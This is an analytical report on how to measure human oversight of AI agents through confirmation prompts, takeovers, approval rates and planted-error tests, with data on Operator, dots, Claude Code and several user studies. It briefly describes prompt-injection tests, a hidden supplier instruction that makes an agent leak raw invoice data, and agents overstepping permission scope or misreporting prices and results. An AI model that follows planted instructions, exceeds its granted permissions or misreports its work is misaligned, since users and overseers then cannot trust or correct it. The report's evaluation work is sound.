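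OpenAI's automated monitoring can also add human involvement. It covers all external use of Astra that involves tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If the monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent can continue. In a product that a developer has built on the model, the task stops. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work but hasn't published how often, so the drop from 720 approvals to three may not be the total change in interruptions for someone using Astra.

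### Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents

Confirmations are more of a problem when the user is away from the screen. OpenAI's dots are agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. They do recurring work and contact their users through ChatGPT, text message, email or Slack. If a dot needs approval overnight, it either waits until morning or acts without approval.

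OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority among the agent's instructions than the equivalent policy has in Codex. Testers OpenAI had asked to attack the system then found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and sought confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the policy and repeated some of the tests. It reports that the changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission. Some confirmations therefore still apply when a user tells a dot to work entirely alone.

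Asking the user also seems to be part of how dots resist prompt injection. In each of 100 test runs, OpenAI sent a dot 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. In the records OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user. OpenAI didn't report how many messages the user would have received, which matters because someone who gets dozens of warnings a day may stop reading them.

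A second model can answer some confirmation questions instead of the user. OpenAI adapted Auto-review for dots and tested it on 30 disallowed actions in each of six categories, including spending money without sufficient approval. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which is when the user's own answer would be most useful. With only 30 actions per category, though, a single miss changes that category's result by more than three percentage points.

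Dots did better when someone clearly withdrew permission. In a test where the situation changed partway through a task, they behaved correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which permissions explicitly changed.

The dots had more trouble keeping permissions separate across a series of tasks. OpenAI gave each dot a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. The dot's permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and the confirmation policy. OpenAI found moderate scope violations in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. A moderate violation might be carrying information into an unrelated task or editing a shared document. None of the violations were severe.

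If each intervening task carried the same independent risk, doubling the number of tasks would have raised the rate from 8.6% to about 16.5%. The observed rise is a little larger. Dots may mix up permissions more as their history gets longer, but the difference could also be chance. Giving the model an explicit budget for reasoning improved the result with ten tasks.

Either way, the total risk grows with the number of tasks, and a dot that works for months will do far more than ten tasks. An approval can also go out of date. Someone who lets a dot use the customer list for Monday's mailing hasn't necessarily agreed to its use on Friday. Asking again for each task would solve this, but it would bring back many of the interruptions that an always-on agent is meant to avoid.

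### Approval before the agent starts

Some users would rather make one decision at the start than answer repeated prompts. Codex has a Full Access mode in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything, and Claude in Chrome lets users skip all approvals. In both cases, the user approves every action in advance without knowing what the actions will be.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts drive people to such settings. They also found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any Python program. Automated review reduces the number of human approvals, but it can still increase oversight when users have these habits. If a user would otherwise read every request, it removes a person from nearly all of the decisions.

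Payment schemes offer a more precise form of advance approval. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, under which a user digitally signs a mandate for a purchase. If the user is present, they approve the items and price in the finished cart, much as an Operator user would at checkout. If they will be away, they sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a time window, and the agent can buy when an offer meets them. The signed mandate gives the seller and payment company a record of what the user authorised.

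Unlike a confirmation prompt, a limit that the payment system enforces works even if the agent doesn't ask the user. If Fowler's card had required a mandate, Operator couldn't have bought the $31 eggs, because he had asked only for a search. A mandate for a dozen eggs at no more than $10, including fees, would also have blocked the order. But a mandate enforces only the conditions that the user thought to set. If the user set no delivery date, the mandate would let the agent buy the cheapest eggs even if they arrived a week late.

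Mandates also make human involvement harder to count. If a user signs one mandate for a year of weekly grocery orders, confirmation prompts fall from 52 to zero and approvals fall from 52 to one. How much control the user keeps depends on the mandate's terms. The agent has few choices to make under a $40 weekly limit on a list of named products, but it makes almost all of them if the mandate allows $2,000 a month for "household needs".

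## Takeover and supervised browsing modes

When a user approves a step, the agent still carries it out. In a takeover, the user carries it out. A takeover begins when the user gains control of the browser or computer, and it ends when the agent acts again or the task is over. Answering a question in the chat is not a takeover. There are four main cases:

- **Private details:** the agent reaches a login or payment page and asks the user to type in a password or card number.
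- **Stuck:** the agent can't get any further, for example because a menu won't open, and asks for help.
- **Correction:** the user sees a mistake, fixes it and gives control back.
- **Finishing alone:** the user takes control and completes the job without the agent.

Adding these cases together gives a misleading rate. In this invented example, a company lets its agent stay logged in to websites after the first month, and the agent also becomes less reliable:

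| Takeovers per 100 tasks | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Private details | 40 | 5 |
| Stuck | 8 | 14 |
| Correction | 6 | 9 |
| Finishing alone | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 58 | 36 |

Total takeovers fall by more than a third, while those that suggest a failure rise from 18 to 31. Takeovers for passwords occur because the company decided its agent shouldn't handle them, so even a flawless agent would request just as many.

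Some takeovers are harder to classify. Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep software out, so an agent that stops at one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Users also take control for their own reasons. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025), a study of the research agent of the same name, describes a participant who took over out of curiosity, to look up something outside the task.

### Operator's takeover mode and watch mode

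Operator saw web pages through screenshots. OpenAI trained it to request a takeover for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and to hand back control when it was stuck. Users could also take over at any time. During a takeover, Operator didn't collect or screenshot what the user entered. This kept passwords from the agent, but Operator presumably had to infer from the resulting page what the user had done.

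In watch mode the agent keeps control, but the user must be present. According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, once the agent was working in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Feng and colleagues write that the agent also stopped taking screenshots in watch mode, but OpenAI describes this as part of takeover.

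Pauses in watch mode depend on the user's behavior, so they need to be counted separately from takeovers. Someone who answers the door during a banking task will cause a pause even if the agent is working perfectly. The software also can't detect whether a user who stays is paying attention, and Feng and colleagues compare this to cars that require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

### From ChatGPT agent to the cloud browser

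ChatGPT agent kept both modes, and OpenAI's help page still described them in June 2026. By September, OpenAI had marked the product as no longer available and was directing users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer.

OpenAI's own browser, Atlas, handled logins differently. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent could use any site the user was already signed in to, unless the user chose a logged-out mode. It still paused on certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* that OpenAI withdrew Atlas after about ten months. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as its last day.

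| Product | Date | When a site requires a login | On sensitive sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | From January 2025 | The user takes over | Watch mode |
| ChatGPT agent | From July 2025 | The user takes over, and the login can persist | Watch mode |
| Atlas | October 2025 to August 2026 | The agent uses existing logins | The agent pauses on some sites unless the user is watching |
| Built-in browser in the desktop app | By July 2026 | The agent waits while the user signs in | Help page mentions no watch mode |
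| Cloud browser at launch | July 2026 | The task stops | Help page mentions no watch mode |
| Cloud browser with sign-in | From 25 August 2026 | The user fills in a secure form, and the login persists | Help page mentions no watch mode |

ChatGPT's cloud browser changed most. At launch, it could not sign in to websites or complete payments, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It has since gained a sign-in form, which Notebookcheck dates to 25 August. A second AI model first checks the login request for signs of phishing. The user then types the username and password into the form, which sends them directly to the remote browser without passing them to the agent's model.

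Filling in this form isn't strictly a takeover, because the user never operates the browser. A company that replaced login takeovers with such a form could report far fewer takeovers even though its users still typed the same passwords.

Users can still take over the cloud browser. OpenAI says the agent will ask them to do so if it gets stuck, and they can also request control themselves. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, reported sometimes being unable to take over because the screen had frozen or the login panel didn't appear. On an iPhone, Voorhees took over to get past a CAPTCHA on an Apple site, and the agent then retrieved the data.

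OpenAI appears to have dropped watch mode, which required the user to be present, from the cloud browser. It had warned in the ChatGPT agent system card that it might revisit that rule, which would conflict with one of the cloud browser's main features, the ability to keep working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. The agent pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. By default it also asks before visiting a new website, but on an approved site the user can be absent until the next request.

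### Stopping halfway and handing back control

If the user takes control just as the agent clicks "Pay", the software may not be able to determine whether the shop received the order, and clicking again could charge the user twice. The agent or the user should check the order history before trying again.

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by showing the user each action before it happens. The research agent, a Chrome extension, highlights the button it is about to click, explains why, and goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds. The delay gives the user time to prevent a mistake, but it could add more than three minutes to a 40-action task.

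After a mistake, the user may want to undo some of the agent's work. They can easily empty a shopping cart but usually can't unsend an email. Four of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a way to correct an earlier step and have the agent repeat everything after it. That would work well for a search, but if the later steps included a purchase, the agent could buy the same thing again.

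The agent also needs information about what the user changed. If a user takes over to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday, an agent that resumes with its old plan may change the date back. CowPilot avoids this by recording the user's clicks, typing and scrolling. A language model removes irrelevant actions and rewrites the rest in the format of the agent's own actions, so the agent resumes with a single history. Magentic-UI instead asks users to tell the agent about their changes, which fails if they forget.

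A product should record a takeover in which the user changes a date but not one in which the user enters a password, and a separate sign-in form makes it easier to treat the two differently. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots during a takeover. It then tried to continue from where it had left off, but OpenAI warned that the agent sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user to take over again.

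### What CowPilot and Magentic-UI measured

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted websites. Three of the researchers acted as the users. The agent ran on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the table gives averages per task:

| Setup | Success | Agent's steps | Human's steps | Interventions | Completed by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
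| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o with a human | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Llama with a human | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5% |
| Human alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | None | None |

With GPT-4o, the human did 15.2% of the steps. Users intervened about 1.6 times as often with Llama as with GPT-4o, but they did 3.6 times as many steps because each intervention was longer. The number of interventions therefore understates the difference in human work between the two models.

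The last column counts the tasks in which the agent took the final step. Human help nearly doubled GPT-4o's success rate but raised the share of tasks that the agent finished by only four percentage points. Most of the additional successes therefore seem to be tasks that a human finished. A product's metrics would not show this if they counted every takeover alike. The sample is small, and the people helping were researchers who built the system, so they probably knew better than most users when to step in.

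The 20 participants in the study by Guo and colleagues also used CowPilot. On ten set tasks, they were in control for an average of 24 out of 117 seconds. If they watched the agent for the other 93 seconds, the average task took nearly two minutes of their time, and a takeover count would leave out most of it. One group of participants never intervened, so a product's takeover rate can change simply because different people start using it.

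The researchers also trained models to predict when a user would step in. The best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same score as a rule that never predicts an intervention, because interventions are rare. Unlike that rule, it caught some interventions. The researchers then built an agent that used such predictions to ask for input only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen users rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the original agent. Only four of the 16 had tried both versions, and they might have rated the second one higher because they had more practice.

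Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with two language models simulating users, on 162 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web research and work with files. The agent used GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other ran on GPT-4o with extra information about how to solve each question.

| Setup | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help | Requests per question with any |
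|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None | None |
| With the stronger simulated user | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| With the informed simulated user | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The 10% is a rate of help requests, not takeovers. The simulated user had no tools, so it could answer the agent's questions but not control the browser. The 10% also understates the help the agent received. The informed user raised the score by almost 22 points, more than help on 10% of the questions could add. That user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer on 18% of questions, when the agent had none.

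The rate of help requests is also partly a design choice. Mozannar and colleagues instructed the agent to try everything else before asking for help, an instruction they describe as a setting developers can adjust. A developer could lower the rate by rewriting one sentence, without improving the agent.

The same team also observed 12 real users for an hour each as they ran three tasks at once, including a pizza order. It didn't publish a takeover count for them, but their reasons for taking control included the agent's slowness and mistakes such as looking up Monday prices instead of weekend ones. Two participants wanted the agent to know their passwords, two wanted full control, and one wanted a mixture.

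All these results come from models that are several generations old, and current agents probably get stuck less often. The studies are still useful for deciding what to count, but they can't show how often people take over in 2026.

### What companies would have to log

OpenAI gives no takeover counts in its announcement of Operator, its system card for ChatGPT agent or its help pages for the later browsers. The usage statistics field in the AI Agent Index's entry on ChatGPT agent contains only a description of watch mode.

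OpenAI's business customers couldn't easily have counted takeovers, because the compliance logs for ChatGPT agent included conversations but not the agent's individual actions on its virtual computer. OpenAI probably had some of the data, since it didn't count login steps and clarifications toward users' monthly message limits and so had to tell them apart from new requests.

To produce useful rates, a company would have to record the following for every task, including tasks with no takeover:

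| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent or the user started the takeover | Separates requests for help from corrections |
| The reason, such as a login, a CAPTCHA or an error | Separates privacy rules from failures |
| Whether the user actually got control | Reveals failed takeovers like those Voorhees described |
| The number of human steps and the time they took | Separates one click from half the job |
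| Whether the agent acted again afterwards | Shows who finished the task |
| Whether the site had a saved login or payment card | Shows which takeovers the product avoided |
| Whether the task succeeded | Shows whether fewer takeovers meant better work |

None of this requires recording what the user typed. The hardest item to record is why a user started a takeover, since the software detects only that someone took control. A company could ask a sample of users afterwards, as Guo and colleagues did.

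### Whether saved logins lower takeovers without making agents better

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks on a website that requires a login, and completes 70 of them once it is signed in. The user has to sign in 100 times if the login expires after every task, but only five times if it lasts for 20 tasks. Sign-ins fall by 95%, and the agent still completes 70 tasks.

OpenAI's products work this way. The cloud browser stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. Voorhees signed in on an iPhone and found that the agent also had access when used from a Mac. ChatGPT can also work in the user's own Chrome tabs, where it can fill in forms and send messages (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). If the user is already signed in there, the agent doesn't need to ask for a password. Operator already had a button for logging out of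 every site, so saved logins are not entirely new.

Stored payment cards have a similar effect. The delivery service where Operator bought the $31 eggs already had the customer's card on file. If the service had required a card number, Operator should have requested a takeover, and the customer would probably have stopped the order. Takeovers meant for entering private details can also catch mistakes, but not when those details are already stored.

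Saved logins can raise the success rate a little, because the screen can freeze or the agent can lose its place during each sign-in. The product then becomes more reliable even if the agent is no better at the work. Takeovers for other reasons may increase, because users may give the agent harder tasks once signing in is no longer a nuisance.

The documentation therefore supports the idea that saved details can reduce takeovers even if the agent doesn't improve, but nobody has published the size of the effect. A company with the right logs could estimate it by comparing similar tasks on the same website, some with a saved login and some with an expired one. If the agent got stuck equally often in both groups once signed in, the difference in total takeovers would be due to the saved logins.

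## Whether asking a person catches the agent's mistakes

Confirmation and takeover rates matter for safety only if the person who sees a prompt, or watches the screen, has a real chance of stopping a mistake. The mistake has to reach someone in time, and that person has to recognize it:

*Share of mistakes stopped = share that reach a person in time × share that the person catches*

OpenAI's figures for Operator imply about 92% for the first factor and 98% for the second. In experiments with planted errors, people caught between 14% and 76% of the errors, depending on the task and on what they saw on screen.

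### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Before automated review became the default, Claude Code normally asked permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 97%.

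A careful user with a good agent would also approve nearly everything, because there is no reason to refuse a harmless command. These two invented cases have the same approval rate:

| | Good agent, careful user | Poor agent, inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests among them | 30 | 220 |
| Harmful requests the user refuses | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
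| Harmful requests the user approves | 0 | 190 |

The simplest way to test whether people catch harmful requests is to plant some. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

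The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. People guarding their own files would probably block more than 13.6%, but even at three times that rate they would still approve most of the commands.

If Operator's users had been as inattentive as these testers, confirmations would have stopped about 12.5% of its mistakes instead of the 90% that OpenAI estimated. The 12.5% figure is probably too low for shopping, since most people can judge a price more easily than a line of code.

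Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users reject some plans only because they prefer another approach, but the rejections still suggest that people read a plan before answering.

The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If users switch off only the routine prompts, a larger share of the remaining ones will deserve a refusal. The approval rate could then fall while users check less of the agent's work.

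People also approve requests without reading them because they are in a hurry. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

### Mistakes that look like success

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch errors that are harder to see than a dangerous command shown in a prompt. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the supplied checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects.

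In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A product that measured oversight by counting keystrokes could therefore miss some of the most effective oversight.

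Participants' alertness faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if visible failures keep people alert, users may get worse at catching mistakes as agents make fewer of them.

People using a computer-use agent had similar trouble. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

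In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two. Checking an agent's work against its own log can't reveal a mistake that also appears in the log.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In another study, 12 participants found errors faster with the display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Shorter review times could therefore look like progress in a product's metrics even if users caught no more mistakes.

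### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether watching an agent protects people from websites built to mislead them. They built mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 manipulative designs. One site added an extra item to the cart. Others used false urgency, repeated interruptions, confusingly worded checkboxes or pre-ticked consent boxes.

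Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed. The table shows how often they avoided the manipulation, with 10 to 12 people behind each rate for a single design:

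| Design | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 90% | 98% |

Across all 16 designs, the average rose from 72% to 85%. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but their table shows improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two.

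Much of this result is due to Operator itself. When the researchers ran it without a participant, it avoided the 11 designs in the last row and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. For those 11, an overseer mostly had to leave the agent alone. The other five are a better test of human judgment. On those, people avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when they worked alone, but they still failed almost half the time despite being prompted at the right moment.

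Inattention doesn't fully explain these failures, because participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to. Some manipulations worked because they seemed normal. One participant accepted that registration was required because some websites do require an account before a user can post. Asking whether to create the account wouldn't correct that belief unless the agent also told the user that registration was optional.

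Participants often protected themselves by ending the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This counted as a success even if they hadn't spotted the manipulation. Every site contained a manipulation, so the study couldn't measure how often these users would have stopped a harmless task.

Supervising Operator also had drawbacks. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. When supervising, they tended to look only at the item or browser tab Operator had chosen, and several never saw the alternatives. They also felt less in control, especially when Operator chose between reasonable options without asking.

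The split screen made this worse. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the live actions, and they often missed an action because the screen changed while they were reading. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice, since the display showed only its actions. Following the agent left less attention for the website. Tang and colleagues suggest putting explanations and warnings directly on the web page so users only have to look in one place.

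### Showing the consequence instead of the next step

Some requests look harmless even to an attentive user, because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

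The researchers compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The simplest screen described only the next action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user still had to decide whether that broke the rules.

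| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instructions and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence for that is weaker. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, where users approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

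Better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more in ordinary use, where few requests are harmful. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with the short description, the consequence screen would stop about three more harmful requests, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and add almost five hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but hardly for every click. People might also become less careful if nearly every request they saw was legitimate.

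Hossain and colleagues assumed in the experiment that the stated consequence was correct. In a separate test, the software meant to detect such consequences raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. If the software missed a violation, the user would see a reassuring screen, and the researchers recommend studying whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

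### How often to ask during a long task

An agent can't reasonably ask for confirmation before every step if reading each prompt properly takes half a minute. Asking only at the end is also risky, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models the problem as choosing when to interrupt so that the user gets a correct result in the least time.

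The model is based on how eight people dealt with agents' errors in a preliminary study. They first confirmed whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they searched the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from there. If every step takes the same time, the expected time from the last confirmed step *i*, with the next check at step *j*, is:

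*T(i, j) = C + P × R(j) + Σ Qₘ × ((m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × A + R(m − 1))*

- *C* is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step *j*.
- *P* is the chance that all the steps since *i* are right.
- *Qₘ* is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*. The sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*.
- *D* is the time needed to inspect one step when looking for a mistake.
- *F* is the time needed to explain the correction.
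- *A* is the time the agent takes to redo one step.
- *R* is the shortest expected time from a confirmed step to the end of the task.

The first two terms cover the case in which the check finds nothing wrong, and the sum accounts for each possible mistake. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks that minimizes the total.

In an example task with two steps, each step has a 90% chance of being right. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. The time spent explaining a correction can be left out, because the user has to explain it no matter when the check happens.

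Once the first step is confirmed, the expected time for checking the second is *R(1)* = 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 20 + *R(1)*), or 13.9 seconds. *R(1)* appears on both sides because the agent may make the same mistake again. The two strategies then compare as follows:

- **Check both steps:** *T* = 10 + 0.9 × 13.9 + 0.1 × (5 + 20 + *T*), which gives 27.8 seconds.
- **Check only at the end:** *T* = 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 40 + *T*) + 0.09 × (10 + 20 + 13.9), which gives 20.5 seconds.

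Checking once is therefore faster. But if each step has only a 50% chance of being right, checking both steps is faster, taking 90 seconds instead of 102.5 for a single check at the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Each check was also quicker because users had fewer steps to think about.

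Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Only one of each participant's seven trials had no mistake. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no mistake, and checks would only add time to those tasks. The average saving in everyday use would therefore probably be smaller.

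The model also assumes that users recognize a mistake whenever they check, which the other experiments call into question. Even in the preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Because the model counts only time, it treats every mistake as something the agent can redo. Redoing a task doesn't undo an email sent to the wrong person, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

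### Users who can't watch the screen

Blind users have to check an agent's work with a screen reader, which presents the page piece by piece, so checking can take much of the effort the agent was supposed to save. *Morae* (2025) found that blind and low-vision participants completed 40% of tasks with an agent and 25% with a screen reader alone, but had limited awareness of what the agent was doing.

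Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, followed eight blind people who used a GPT-5-based agent on their own computers for three weeks. The agent fully carried out 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and completed part of another 34%. Partial successes can be especially hard to detect without sight. For example, the agent changed a document's font but not its size, or chose to save a file as a PDF but never pressed the final button.

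In another case the agent wrongly reported that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins. A user who relied on that report would have had no reason to keep looking. The study measured how often the agent succeeded but not how many errors the users missed, so it can't show how much worse their oversight was than a sighted person's.

One participant wanted the agent to ask "before clicking something important". A spoken confirmation prompt would help only if its details were correct. Operator misreported the price of the eggs it bought, an error that a blind user would have had more trouble noticing than a sighted user. Some participants avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents, so they would see few prompts for high-stakes actions.

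Sighted users also stop watching when they have other work to do. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers told the agent to make two errors in each column. Participants supervised it through an ordinary chat window, a chat window with a small text display at the side, or Sidekick.

Sidekick's side display shows a short summary, a picture of the agent's screen and a color that changes from green through yellow and orange to red as the agent gets stuck. The agent pauses at red. When the user returns to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replays what the agent has done.

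| Display | Spreadsheet errors left | Switches between tasks | Monitoring time per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.51 | 13.3 | 12.8 seconds |
| Chat and side text | 2.32 | 11.7 | 10.5 seconds |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 12.5 | 8.6 seconds |

People using Sidekick left about half as many errors as those using chat, but the differences in how often they switched to look at the agent and how long they monitored it weren't statistically significant. A company that counted only how often users looked at the agent would have missed the improvement. The plain text display had little effect, partly because its color never changed, which one participant said made it seem that "everything was fine".

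### What fewer prompts can mean

A fall in the number of prompts is a loss of oversight if the agent stops asking about harmful actions. It can be a gain if the agent drops only needless questions and users read the rest. Suppose 10,000 actions include 20 harmful ones, and compare three invented agents:

| | Asks often | Asks seldom, at the right points | Asks seldom, at the wrong points |
|---|---|---|---|
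| Prompts | 720 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful actions among them | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Share the user catches | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Harmful actions stopped | About 2 | About 7 | About 1 |

The last two agents ask for confirmation equally often, 94% less than the first, but one protects its user far better than the first agent does and the other protects its user less. Their confirmation recall differs, at 60% and 10%, but the first agent has the highest recall, at 90%. The agent with 60% recall ranks first only when the measure also includes the share of mistakes that users catch when asked.

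To show that fewer prompts have not weakened oversight, companies would therefore need to publish how often users catch planted errors, along with the prompt counts. They could run these tests in real products with consenting users, as long as neither approving nor refusing a planted request causes harm. The planted requests would have to be rare, because people who expect a test will read more carefully than usual. The results should also include how many legitimate requests users refused, since someone who refuses everything would catch every error.

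The same test would work for employees who approve refunds proposed by a customer-service agent. A business could add a few ineligible requests to the queue and count how many its staff approve. If staff approve most of these, the approval step mainly delays refunds, no matter how often it is used.

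## Whether customer-service and computer-use agents follow the trend in coding agents

Coding agents increasingly work without asking for approval, and it is tempting to assume that agents in other fields are going the same way. The argument for a common trend has four premises:

1. Human involvement in coding agents is falling.
2. Handoffs, confirmations and takeovers measure the same thing as the signals in coding.
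3. Handoffs are falling in customer service.
4. Confirmations and takeovers are falling in browser and computer use.

Programmers approve fewer of their coding agents' actions than they used to, but they still correct the agents. At businesses that use Fin, a smaller share of customers probably reach a human representative than before. No company has published the counts needed to tell whether browser and computer-use agents follow the same trend.

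### What has fallen in coding

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people supervise Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time.

This compares users with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't show a change from one year to the next. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, which means anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

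The average auto-approval rate can fall even while every user grants more autonomy with practice. If newer users auto-approve 20% of sessions and experienced users 40%, and each group accounts for half of the sessions, the overall rate is 30%. If new customers raise the newer users' share to 80%, the overall rate drops to 24%. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a drop like this could easily happen.

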